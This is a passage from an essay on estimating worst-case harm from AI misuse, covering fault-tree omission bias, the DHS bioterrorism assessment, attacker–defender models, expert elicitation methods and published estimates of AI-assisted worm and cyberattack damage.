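| Mechanics, no starting, ignition or mischief branches | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

In the first pruned group, the share for "other" should have been six times as large as in the full-tree group, but it was only about twice as large. Most of the missing share went to the branches that the students could still see. The battery, for example, got 43% of failures instead of 26%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as laypeople. That is slightly harsh, since the mechanics gave "other" about half of what they should have and the students only about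 a third, but the mechanics' experience still did not make up for the three missing branches.

A second study repeated the finding. It also found that people who saw a pruned tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start. This matters more for a worst-case estimate, because leaving out causes lowered people's estimate of the total as well as changing how they divided it up. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, report that people judged the tree about equally complete whether or not half of the causes were missing.

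The experiment was limited by its small groups and by taking the "correct" share from other people's answers rather than from records of breakdowns. The results show that people's estimates depend on which causes they are shown, but not which group was closer to the truth about cars.

There are several possible reasons for the effect. People may judge a cause to be common if examples come easily to mind, which psychologists call availability, and a diagram brings only some causes to mind. They may also be unsure where a cause belongs and put it under a branch they can see, such as putting a loose ignition wire under "battery". Or they may trust the person who drew the tree to have included everything important. That trust would often be reasonable, and then a small share for "other" would not be a mistake.

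*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested all three explanations. The study varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and separately examined how people thought of causes and how they sorted them into categories. It concluded that availability broadly threatens likelihood estimates and that ambiguous categories could add to the problem. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* compared experts with laypeople and found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully for the missing branches.

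This error can be avoided when the failures are familiar. A garage, for example, can estimate "other" by counting all the cars that failed to start and subtracting the failures it can explain. Assessors of a new capability have no such total, so they have to judge the size of "other" directly, with their own list in front of them, which is how the participants in these experiments went wrong.

### The bioterrorism risk assessment

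Unlike a car breakdown, an attack may be planned by someone who knows which routes the defenders are watching. American risk analysts argued about how to allow for this after the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006. A presidential directive had called for such assessments every two years to guide government spending on biodefence.

The assessment ranked 28 biological agents by risk. It used an event tree that started with a group's decision to attack, continued through its choices of target and agent, and ended with the consequences. Dozens of experts estimated the probabilities of the events in the tree, including the attackers' choices, and computer models calculated the consequences.

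DHS asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the method. The Council's report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), found mathematical and statistical mistakes, and models far more detailed than the data could support. It also questioned how DHS had modelled terrorists' behaviour. Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), who were members of the review committee, explain this objection in a commentary, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. The experts had given probabilities for terrorists' decisions as they would for an earthquake or a reactor failure. But attackers, unlike earthquakes, may well move to another target when one is protected.

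Parnell and colleagues also argued that multiplying many small probabilities makes serious threats look negligible. They wrote that experts using this method before September 11, 2001, would have given small probabilities to both the target and the weapon the attackers chose, and would have dismissed the risk. This part of the argument is weaker, because dividing the total risk among a tree's many branches can make each one look small while the total is still right. The more serious fault is that the probabilities in the tree stay the same when the defences change.

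The committee recommended models that derive attackers' actions from their aims and options. It wrote in its draft that the probability of an attacker's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". One model treats both sides' actions as decisions and only the results as uncertain. Another has three stages: the defender invests in protection, the attacker sees this and responds, and the defender then reacts with whatever the investment made available. A third uses game theory.

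DHS (2008) replied that its intelligence analysts had already accounted for terrorists' aims and decisions in their probability estimates. It also thought the committee's models overestimated terrorists by assuming that they know which choices will lead to the most harm. DHS called this worst-case planning and said that even the US government could not always predict the consequences of an attack. A realistic model would have to use the consequences that terrorists expect, and DHS said it had no data on those.

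DHS had a point if the aim was to rank threats by how likely they were to cause harm. But for a worst-case estimate, it makes sense to assume a capable and well-informed attacker, as long as the assessors state that assumption. DHS also complained that the committee had called the method "adequate but incomplete" in an interim report and then advised against using it at all. After the final report, DHS said it would include all "credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in later assessments.

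### Threat × vulnerability × consequence

Government analysts also used a simpler formula to set priorities for protecting infrastructure. It multiplies the probability of an attack (threat), the chance that the attack succeeds (vulnerability) and the harm per success (consequence). *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) criticises this formula. The criticism also matters for AI, because Murray and colleagues multiply the chance of success by the harm per success in their formula for AI misuse.

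One of Cox's objections is that the formula's terms can depend on one another. Suppose two sites each face one attempt a year and a success at either does 100 units of harm. At the first site, attacks succeed 10% of the time when the guards are present and 90% of the time when they are away. The guards are present half the time, so the average is 50%, and the formula gives a risk of 50 units a year. At the second site, attacks always have a 60% chance of success, so the risk is 60 and the site appears to need protection more. But if attackers at the first site wait until the guards are away, its true risk is 90.

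An analyst who knew this could put 90% into the formula and get the right answer, but the correct figure depends on the attackers' patience as well as on the site. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, discuss an attacker who strikes only when the chance of success is high enough. A more patient attacker waits longer and has a higher success rate, but the formula does not account for patience.

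Brown and Cox also show how a risk ranking can become wrong once an attacker learns it. Suppose that experts rank five attacks from most to least likely and an attacker sees the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two, because the defenders may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they look too hard, and so chooses the third. The two attacks ranked most likely now have a probability of zero, however carefully the experts ranked them. An attacker who doesn't know which attacks would work might instead use the ranking as a guide and choose the one the experts thought most likely to succeed.

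Barry Ezell, who had defended the formula with several colleagues, answered that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) replied that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they don't have. Ezell also objected that small invented examples don't show that the alternative methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox said that one counterexample disproves a general claim. That is true, but it doesn't show how well their own methods would work with thousands of possible attacks and little data.

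### Attacker–defender models

Attacker–defender models make the attacker's choice part of the calculation. The simplest kind has two levels. For each possible defence, the analyst finds the attack that would do the most harm, and then selects the defence for which that harm is smallest:

min over d of [ max over a of H(d, a) ]

Here d is the defence, a is the attack and H(d, a) is the harm a causes when d is in place. In this invented example, the defender can protect against only one of two routes, and each entry is the harm in arbitrary units.

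| | Attacker takes route A | Attacker takes route B |
|---|---|---|
| Defender protects against A | 10 | 60 |
| Defender protects against B | 100 | 20 |

Suppose first that experts think there is a 20% chance of route A and an 80% chance of route B, and that these figures stay fixed. Protecting against A gives an expected harm of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 60, or 50 units. Protecting against B gives 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 20, or 36 units, so the defender protects against B. An attacker who notices this will switch to A and do 100 units of harm.

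The attacker–defender model accounts for the switch. If the defender protects against A, the attacker's best response is B, which causes 60 units of harm. If the defender protects against B, the attacker uses A, which causes 100. The defender should now protect against A and accept a worst case of 60. A defender who can keep the decision secret may do better by choosing at random. Protecting against A about 62% of the time reduces the expected harm to about 45 units, whichever route the attacker takes.

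Adversarial risk analysis drops the assumption that the attacker knows everything. The defender models the attacker's decision from the attacker's point of view, assigning probabilities to whatever the defender doesn't know about the attacker's goals, beliefs and resources. The defender then uses this model to calculate the probability of each attack.

In the example, suppose that an attacker who cannot see the defence always takes route B, and let q be the chance that the attacker can see it. Protecting against A still leaves an expected loss of 60 units, because the attacker takes B in either case. Protecting against B leaves an expected loss of 100q + 20(1 − q), or 20 + 80q, which is less than 60 only if q is below one half. The disagreement between DHS and the committee about how clever terrorists are then becomes a disagreement about the value of q, which somebody still has to estimate.

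### The route that is not in the table

Now suppose there is a third route, C, that nobody has thought of. It would do 300 units of harm if the defender protects against A and 80 if the defender protects against B.

| | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender protects against A | 10 | 60 | 300 |
| Defender protects against B | 100 | 20 | 80 |

A defender who knows only about A and B will protect against A and report a worst case of 60 units. An attacker who knows about C can do 300 units of harm, five times that estimate. With the full table, the defender would have protected against B and kept the worst case to 100. The missing column makes the estimate too low and leads the defender to choose the wrong defence.

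Adding an option can never lower the maximum. If L is the set of listed attacks and T is the set of all the attacks that are really possible, then for any defence d:

max over L of H(d, a) ≤ max over T of H(d, a)

Even if every number in the table is right, the worst case over the listed attacks is a lower limit on the true worst case, because the modelled attacker can choose only from the defender's list. People often read it as an upper limit because the model assumes such a capable attacker. Good defences against the listed attacks may also give attackers more reason to look for one that isn't on the list.

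Brown and Cox suggest a partial remedy for cases where attackers know more than defenders. In their example, attack A has a 30% chance of succeeding and attack B a 60% chance, and the attacker will choose whichever looks more likely to work. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, which cuts the harm from a success by 90%, or lightly against both, which cuts it by 80%. The defender's best choice depends on what the attacker can find out beforehand. The table shows the expected harm under their figures, with the harm from an undefended success set at 100 units.

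| What the attacker can find out first | Protect heavily against A | Protect heavily against B | Protect lightly against both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60 | 6 | 12 |
| Whether B would work | 61.2 | 18 | 14.4 |
| Whether each would work | 45 | 34.2 | 14.4 |

An analyst who ignores the attacker's research will look only at the first row and protect heavily against B. That choice is worse than light protection against both if the attacker can find out whether B would work, because an attacker who learns that B would fail will try A instead. A defender who doesn't know which row applies can choose the defence whose highest expected harm is lowest. Light protection against both has a highest expected harm of 14.4 units, compared with 34.2 for protecting against B alone and 61.2 for A alone. Brown and Cox call this method robust optimisation. It protects against wrong probabilities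 for A and B, but an attack in neither column can still get through.

### What a partial list is good for

Defenders of scenario lists can reply that setting priorities doesn't require a complete list. DHS said that the White House and its own senior staff wanted to know the relative risks of different agents, not the absolute risk, and that the rankings helped them. DHS also ran a simpler analysis alongside the event tree, and this second analysis confirmed 75–80% of the priorities.

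Brown and Cox accept part of this argument. They point out that more information has no value if it wouldn't change a decision, so a partial understanding of the possible attacks may be enough to find the best defence. If B is a better attack than A on any reasonable estimate, more precise figures for either would help the defender little. A list can also help against attacks that aren't on it when one protection works against many attacks, as backups do against most ways of losing data.

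Neither point helps much with the worst case. Both DHS analyses compared the same 28 agents, so their agreement is no evidence about anything missing from the list. The assessment also expressed each agent's risk as a share of the total for the list. The shares would have added up to 100% however much was missing, as they did for the students who divided 100 delays among the branches they could see.

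## How expert judgement is collected and turned into numbers

Every attacker–defender model needs probabilities, but there are few records from which to estimate them for attacks that have never happened. DHS got its figures from dozens of experts, and assessors of AI misuse often get theirs from experts too. Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining and combining such judgements. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, reserve it for questions that the available data cannot answer. They dismiss informal methods, such as round-table discussions, as unscientific.

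### From question to estimate

The organisers start by choosing the experts. Hanea and colleagues report that current advice is to use between four and ten. With fewer than five, one unusual answer can shift the average a long way, and beyond about twelve, each extra person adds very little. Credentials and recommendations from colleagues don't predict who will judge uncertain facts well, so organisers do better to recruit people with varied knowledge than the most eminent people.

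Experts need a question whose answer someone could check, such as "How much money will British banks report losing to impersonation fraud in 2027?" A question like "How dangerous is AI-assisted fraud?" has no checkable answer, and experts can each interpret it differently without noticing.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour pilot in which cybersecurity experts estimated a criminal group's chance of completing one step of an attack with a language model's help. They based their estimates on the hardest test task the model could solve. They soon wanted to know whether the model could solve the task every time or only once, how good the victim's defences were and how long the criminals had. The organisers later dropped answers from two people who had misread the question.

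Each expert makes a first estimate alone and writes down the reasons, so that a senior or confident colleague can't influence it. In most procedures the experts then see one another's answers, discuss them and revise their own in private. In the pilot, which allowed five minutes of discussion per task, one expert's estimate for the easiest task fell from 75% to 30%. Finally, analysts combine the estimates into one.

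### Delphi and IDEA

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the best-known procedure, Delphi, in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire separately, a coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, and the experts answer again. The rounds usually continue until the answers converge or stop changing. Anonymity keeps forceful people from dominating. Convergence is weak evidence of accuracy, however, because people may move towards the middle without learning anything.

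The IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", is a modified Delphi method in which experts give estimates privately in two rounds. They talk between rounds to share evidence and clear up different readings of the question, but they don't have to agree. For each quantity they give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between those limits. Asking for the limits and the confidence separately tends to reduce overconfidence.

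Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the protocol on 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many turtles would be stranded. They randomly divided 76 participants into eight groups and compared their estimates with the real figures once these were known. The groups' combined estimates were almost always more accurate than individuals' estimates, and both improved in the second round. However, scientists regularly monitor these quantities, so the participants were estimating the next value in a familiar series.

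### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model in the late 1980s to give more weight to experts who have shown they can judge their own uncertainty. Experts answer the study's main questions, along with test questions from their own field whose answers the organisers know or soon will. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from food safety, which is how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested in 2016 contained salmonella (the answer was 200).

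For each question an expert typically gives three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These divide the possible answers into four ranges. Over many questions, the truth should fall in the ranges 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The calibration score measures how well an expert's record fits that pattern:

calibration = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ))

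Here N is the number of test questions, pᵢ is the expected share of answers in range i, and sᵢ is the actual share. The sum grows as the actual shares move further from the expected ones, and χ²₃ is a standard statistical distribution that describes how large this mismatch would be by chance. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

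With ten test questions, the expert scores 0.83 if the true answers fall in the four ranges 1, 4, 4 and 1 times. If the counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, the expert's 90% range has missed six of the ten answers, and the score is about 0.002.

A second score, for information, rewards narrow ranges. Doubling it corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% range. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight:

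weight ∝ calibration × information

If the first expert has an information score of 0.5 and the second has 1.5, the products are 0.415 and 0.003. The first expert gets more than 99% of the weight even without a cut-off, although the second gave much narrower ranges. With a suitable cut-off, experts cannot expect to improve their long-run scores by misstating their beliefs.

| | Delphi | IDEA | Classical model |
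|---|---|---|---|
| Contact between experts | Anonymous written summaries | Discussion between two rounds | Little before they answer |
| Revised estimates | Until answers settle | Once | None |
| Usual way of combining | Median or average | Average, sometimes weighted | Average weighted by test scores |

### The dispute over weights

The obvious alternative to performance weights is to weight every expert equally. Analysts can rarely compare the two methods on the questions of interest, because nobody knows the answers, so they compare them on the test questions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set the weights using 80% of the test questions and scored the combined estimates on the rest. They repeated this for every possible split, of which there are 45 when a study has ten test questions. Performance weights did better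 than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, a result that would occur about once in a thousand times if the methods were equally good. Cooke and colleagues later extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

Performance weights won those comparisons on a score that multiplies calibration by information, which is higher when ranges are narrower. On calibration alone, equal weights did better in the 49 studies, averaging 0.54 against 0.43 for performance weights. Giving up some calibration for narrower ranges may suit a government estimating next year's food poisoning cases. In a worst-case estimate, a range that wrongly leaves out a disaster may do far more harm than one that is too wide, so an assessor could accept Cooke's results and still choose equal weights.

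Earlier comparisons were less favourable to performance weights. Colson and Cooke recount that Robert Clemen found them ahead in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage in a set of 28 studies but no significant advantage in a set of 40. All three analyses removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer.

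Colson and Cooke argue that this procedure is biased against performance weights. Their example is a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert says the chance of heads is 80% and the other says 20%, so they deserve equal weight and the combined estimate is 50%. Removing one tail makes the first expert look four times as good as the second. The combined chance of tails then drops to 32%, even though the result to be predicted is the missing tail. Removing a head causes the opposite error. The objection is convincing, although Cooke has an obvious interest in the outcome.

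Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe criticised giving some experts' judgements more weight than others' in 2015. Cooke (2015) replied in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* that they had not used the public data on experts' performance. Bolger and Rowe (2015) answered in *There is Data, and then there is Data* that only experiments could settle the matter.

Cooke and colleagues have since tested whether the differences between experts are due to luck. They shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times to create imaginary experts with no consistent ability. If ability made no difference, the real panel's average calibration should beat 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Some experts seem to be consistently better at these questions, but the test doesn't show whether they are also better at questions about unprecedented attacks.

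### Averages and rare events

The choice of average can matter more than the choice of weights when experts disagree about something rare. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack at 1% and another puts it at 0.01%. The arithmetic mean is about 0.5%. The geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.1%. The harmonic mean is about 0.02%, roughly 1/25 of the arithmetic mean.

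The arithmetic mean makes sense if each expert is equally likely to be right. When two estimates differ by orders of magnitude, it depends almost entirely on the higher one. If one expert says 1%, the mean is about 0.5% whether the other says zero or a tiny fraction of a percent. The geometric mean takes the midpoint in orders of magnitude, so neither expert dominates, but a single answer of zero makes the result zero whatever the others say.

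Suppose four experts give an estimate of 0.01% and a fifth gives 1%. The arithmetic mean is 0.21%, the geometric mean 0.025% and the median 0.01%. The median would be the same if the fifth expert had agreed with the others. This is a serious drawback when attack routes may be missing from the list, because the fifth expert may be the only one who has thought of one. That expert may also have been careless, so organisers can ask for the reasons behind the estimates before choosing an average. They can also publish the separate estimates alongside the combined one.

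Averaging the end points of experts' ranges can give a range that all of them consider very unlikely. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6. Averaging their probabilities instead spreads the estimate over both ranges. Colson and Cooke report that averaging the end points failed a standard test of calibration in 18 of 33 studies. In the ground-beef example, the average of 48 experts' middle estimates was 533, but the middle of their combined distribution was close to the true figure of 200.

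### Three-point estimates and Monte Carlo simulation

Once experts have estimated each part of a risk model, analysts have to combine the parts without losing the uncertainty. A three-point estimate gives a low value, a best guess and a high value. Analysts fit a curve through the three points, often a PERT distribution, which peaks at the best guess and has this mean:

mean = (low + 4 × best guess + high) / 6

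The figures in this example are invented, and the low and high values are absolute limits.

| Quantity | Low | Best guess | High | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 5% | 20% | 7% |
| Harm per success | 10 | 50 | 390 | 100 |

Multiplying the three best guesses gives an expected harm of 5 units a year. Multiplying the means gives 21, because each quantity could be further above its best guess than below it. An assessor who used only best guesses would understate the expected harm by a factor of about four.

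A Monte Carlo simulation shows the whole spread of possible harm. The computer draws one value at random from each curve, such as 4 attempts, a 6% chance of success and 120 units of harm per success. It multiplies them and records the result, 28.8 units. After 10,000 repetitions, it sorts the results from lowest to highest, and the 9,500th is the 95th percentile.

In their full method for AI risk, Murray and colleagues draw all the values in one repetition from the same expert. This preserves any tendency for experts who give high figures for one part of an attack to give high figures for other parts.

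The simulation cannot produce more than 702 units (9 × 0.2 × 390), however many times it runs, because the experts' high values set that limit. It also describes uncertainty about the average harm, not how much harm could occur in one terrible year. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably understates the total when rare events can be extremely large, and they recommend modelling those events separately.

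### Asking for each step or for the total

Organisers can ask experts for the chance of each step in an attack and calculate the overall chance, or ask for the overall chance directly. Breaking the estimate into steps shows where experts disagree and which defence would help most. It also lets analysts update the estimate for one step when a new test result arrives, without repeating the whole exercise.

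Errors in the estimates for individual steps compound when the estimates are multiplied together. If an attack has five steps, a 90% chance of success at each gives a 59% chance overall, while an 80% chance at each gives only 33%. Murray and colleagues also point out that experts may imagine different methods at different steps, in which case the combined number doesn't describe any coherent attack.

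Unlisted routes are a bigger problem for a worst-case estimate. Suppose attackers have two known routes to a goal, with a 10% and a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95, or 14.5%. Modellers can add a "leak" term to cover all unlisted routes, like the "all other causes" branch of a fault tree. A 10% leak raises the total to about 23%. Murray and colleagues accept that the term is important but set it to zero for simplicity.

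Experts who estimate the total directly can allow for unlisted routes and for links missing from a model, such as more people attempting an attack once it becomes easier. But nobody else can tell whether they have. An expert who says 23% may have thought of a new route, or may just be more pessimistic about the two already listed.

The two approaches work better together. If the steps add up to 14.5% and the same experts give a direct total of 23%, the organisers can ask why the two figures differ. The cause may be a mistake or a vague feeling of unease, but it may also be a route missing from the list.

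### How expert estimates fail

Most experts give poorly calibrated ranges, and overconfidence is a well-known cause. In a review by Cooke and colleagues, about three-quarters of 530 experts failed a standard calibration test on questions from their own fields. Ranges for unprecedented attacks are unlikely to be better, and setting the upper end of a range too low directly lowers the worst-case estimate.

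Experts also anchor, staying too close to a number or example they have just seen. Hemming and colleagues gave participants background data only where it was public and the question would have been unclear without it. Experts in the AI pilot received a starting figure of 25% for criminals without a language model and then saw test tasks in order of difficulty. Some said afterwards that this had pushed them to raise their estimate with each task. Experts can also anchor on past attacks. Organisers can reduce the problem by asking experts for their own scenarios before showing them any.

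Few people understand both AI and the kind of harm in question. The pilot's organisers invited twenty experts, of whom eleven accepted and seven answered every question. When the same people serve on several panels, agreement between the panels is weaker evidence than it looks. Colson and Cooke excluded a World Health Organization study because its 134 panels shared 72 experts.

Even different people make similar mistakes if they have read the same reports. When the errors of n equally reliable experts have a correlation of ρ, averaging their estimates reduces random error only as much as this number of independent experts would:

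effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors of ten experts have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the average of their estimates is about as accurate as the average from 1.8 independent experts. Adding more experts does not remove an error they all share, such as not knowing about a route of attack.

Discussion can make experts' estimates look more certain than they are. The pilot gave two groups of experts the same material. One group decided that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The other decided that the tasks were too tidy to be good evidence about real attacks, and gave lower estimates. An assessor who had convened only the second group would have seen close agreement and might have mistaken it for certainty.

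Cooke's test questions cannot fix all this, because experts who do well on one kind of question may not do well on another. An expert who accurately predicts next year's reported fraud may be no better than anyone else at judging an attack without precedent. It also takes a long time to learn who was right about a rare event. If the true yearly chance of an attack were 1%, it would take about 300 years for the probability of having seen no attacks to fall below the usual 5% threshold.

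### The case for asking anyway

A company that releases a model without an expert estimate is still relying on someone's belief that the harm will be tolerable, usually without a number or a written reason that others could challenge. Hemming and colleagues' results suggest that a structured group would probably judge better than that one person, at least on questions whose answers can be checked.

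Written estimates also make some mistakes easier to find. Murray and colleagues tested this by secretly changing three of twelve probabilities, and the reasons given for them, before sending all twelve to a cybersecurity expert for review. He objected to all three. The test had only one reviewer, and the mistakes were in numbers he could see. A test of completeness would remove an attack route and check whether reviewers noticed. In the fault-tree experiments, even experienced mechanics largely failed to allow for what was missing.

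The pilot was useful because it showed what the groups disagreed about. Murray and colleagues concluded that more tests of the same kind would not help, and recommended directly measuring how much a model helps people with realistic tasks.

### Language models as estimators

Murray and colleagues found that experts could need up to a month of part-time work to complete one risk model, so they also tried using a language model to make the estimates. They gave it five invented profiles of cybersecurity experts, each with a different background and temperament. For each profile, the model analysed a test task, set a plausible range, checked for signs of over- or underconfidence and gave an estimate. They then took the arithmetic mean of the estimates.

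The estimates rose with the difficulty of the task and changed in sensible ways with the attackers' skill and the strength of the defences. When Murray and colleagues based the estimates on two different benchmarks of similar abilities, the results were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. Estimates can be consistent in these ways and still be inaccurate. The estimates also closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts, but this is weak support because nobody knows which group was right.

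The five profiles are probably much less varied than five people, because they all use the same model, with the same training data and the same gaps. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, the five together would be worth about 1.1 independent experts. A more capable model might know of more attack routes, but running more copies of it would do little to reveal the ones it had missed.

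## Published estimates of damage from AI misuse

Several research groups have estimated the damage from AI misuse. Their results are hard to compare because the groups measured different kinds of harm over different periods and made different assumptions about what AI can do.

### What a destructive worm could cost

A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one computer to another. In a GovAI report on worms, John Halstead and Luca Righetti consider only those that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on many computers. They ask how much the expected economic damage would grow if AI helped many more people write "elite exploits". An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and an elite one works on more than ten million computers, needs no action by the victim and gives the attacker a high degree of control.

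Halstead and Righetti chose this threat partly because it seems to depend on one scarce skill, writing the exploit. Until about 2005, lone hackers regularly released worms that spread widely. Security then improved, and the two major data-destroying attacks since, WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017, came from states. Both used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and someone else had leaked. There are probably still people who would release such a worm but cannot write the exploit.

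Even for these two attacks, the damage is uncertain. The best study of NotPetya that Halstead and Righetti could find estimated $1.8 billion in losses at eight companies and another $7.3 billion in lost revenue further down their supply chains. It left out governments and all Ukrainian companies, although about three-quarters of the infected computers were in Ukraine. It also counted lost sales that rival companies may have picked up. A second calculation, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim about the cost to Ukraine, gives a global total of only $2.6 billion. Halstead and Righetti settled on about $10 billion for NotPetya and $1 billion for WannaCry. Figures for older worms are even less certain. At a congressional hearing in 2003, estimates for a single worm ranged from $500 million to $30 billion.

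They then estimated what the worst versions of the 2017 attacks would have cost, much as Woo did for WannaCry.

| Method | Damage |
|---|---|
| Let WannaCry spread for another 2 to 13 hours at its early rate | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion |
| Apply NotPetya's reported cost to Ukraine, as a share of GDP, to the whole world | $408 billion |
| Apply the reported share of Ukrainian computers lost to the whole world, at $500 each | $25 billion |
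| Use three scenarios that Lloyd's published in 2019 for a similar attack | $85 billion to $193 billion |

The first range is so wide because WannaCry doubled its reach about every 1.2 hours, and the calculation assumes it keeps spreading at that rate until no vulnerable computers are left. A real outbreak would slow down as fewer targets remained and people disconnected their machines. The cost per computer would probably fall too, since a company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have to close. Halstead and Righetti therefore put the worst case at around $100 billion. For an attack today they use $150 billion as a "rough upper bound", reasoning that better security has made the worst 2017 outcomes harder to reach.

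The $150 billion figure is a judgement about what is plausible, and the loss could be larger. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that the limits of a future worm depend on the most advanced offensive methods, which are hard to know without access to classified information.

### How much AI would add

Halstead and Righetti base the worm estimate on a hypothetical study at the end of 2025, which finds that a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers, given a leading AI model, can develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. They also assume that anyone can download the model and that it has no safeguards.

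Their risk model divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, they multiply the chance that its members could launch a destructive worm by the chance that at least one of them would want to. This gives pᵢ, the yearly chance of an attack from that class. They then calculate:

P(at least one attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

expected damage = P(at least one attack) × damage per attack

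For example, a 20% annual chance of an attack that causes $10 billion in damage gives an expected damage of $2 billion a year. The model covers only the first major attack in a year, because that attack might lead companies to improve their security or inspire imitators, and both effects are hard to model.

Halstead and Righetti made their own estimates and also ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. Of the 33 people they invited, 21 replied in the first wave, in July and August 2025: eight cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. In the second wave that winter, 13 superforecasters replied again but only four experts did. The organisers had recruited experts who were easy to reach, and some of them had commented on drafts of the report. Participants received a 16-page background paper that left out Halstead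 and Righetti's estimates to avoid anchoring. They couldn't discuss their answers with one another.

The risk model gave an increase of roughly $1–10 billion a year in expected damage. Halstead and Righetti, the experts and the superforecasters mostly agreed on the order of magnitude, though the 90% intervals within each group spanned a factor of 10 to 100. Some of this agreement came from the method, because Halstead and Righetti supplied the damage per attack and used a range of $1 billion to $150 billion for the survey groups. The groups disagreed considerably about which attackers the risk would come from.

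The survey also asked participants to estimate the overall risk directly. Halstead and Righetti wanted the risk model to show where people disagreed, such as over how willing states would be to attack. They included the direct estimates to allow for anything the model left out. Direct questions also take participants less time.

| Median answer for 2026 | No further AI progress | With the AI capability |
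|---|---|---|
| Experts: chance of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion | about 12% | 41% |
| Superforecasters: the same | about 5% | 15% |
| Experts: expected damage from all destructive worms | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| Superforecasters: the same | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The two lower percentages come from dividing the higher ones by the reported increases of 3.5 and 3 times. For both questions, the capability raises the risk roughly three- to fivefold.

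The respondents' damage totals without further AI progress are about ten times what the historical record suggests. There were two major attacks between 2009 and 2025, which implies about a 13% chance of one each year and average damage of around $1 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti consider the respondents' totals implausible. They argue that worm damage is heavy-tailed, so the biggest attacks should account for most of it, and smaller attacks could not make up the difference.

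That argument is inconclusive because a short record of heavy-tailed losses often misses the largest ones and so understates the average. Both the median expert and the median superforecaster put the chance of total worm damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion in 2026 at about 0.1%, even without better AI, so the respondents evidently did not regard $150 billion as a ceiling. That chance adds $1–10 billion a year to the average, as much as the risk model's entire estimate of the extra damage from AI. Much of the disagreement could therefore come from a probability so small that few people can judge it well.

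The median expert expected AI to reach the specified capability in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, although another passage of the report gives 2032 and 2030. Halstead and Righetti say these forecasts now look conservative. In 2026, after the survey, Anthropic tested its Claude Mythos model on a set of flaws in the Firefox browser. Mythos produced working exploits 181 times, while an earlier Claude model had done so twice in several hundred attempts. Halstead and Righetti did not think their condition had been met, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was public when they wrote. They could not rule out that such a version would meet it.

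The estimate covers only economic damage. It leaves out political effects, harm to health and every other kind of cyberattack, including worms that damage machinery or change their own code after release.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

One detailed model says little about attacks of other kinds. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine, which range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They work at SaferAI and several other organisations, and their method has six steps:

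1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack.
2. Divide each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the harm per success.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who get no useful help from AI.
4. Choose test results that indicate how capable an AI model is.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model with those results.
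6. Combine the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation.

Murray and colleagues say the method should support statements such as being 90% confident that a model with a given score would lead to more than $1 billion in expected damage a year. Such estimates can be checked against actual losses. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage but losses don't change, the mismatch needs to be explained.

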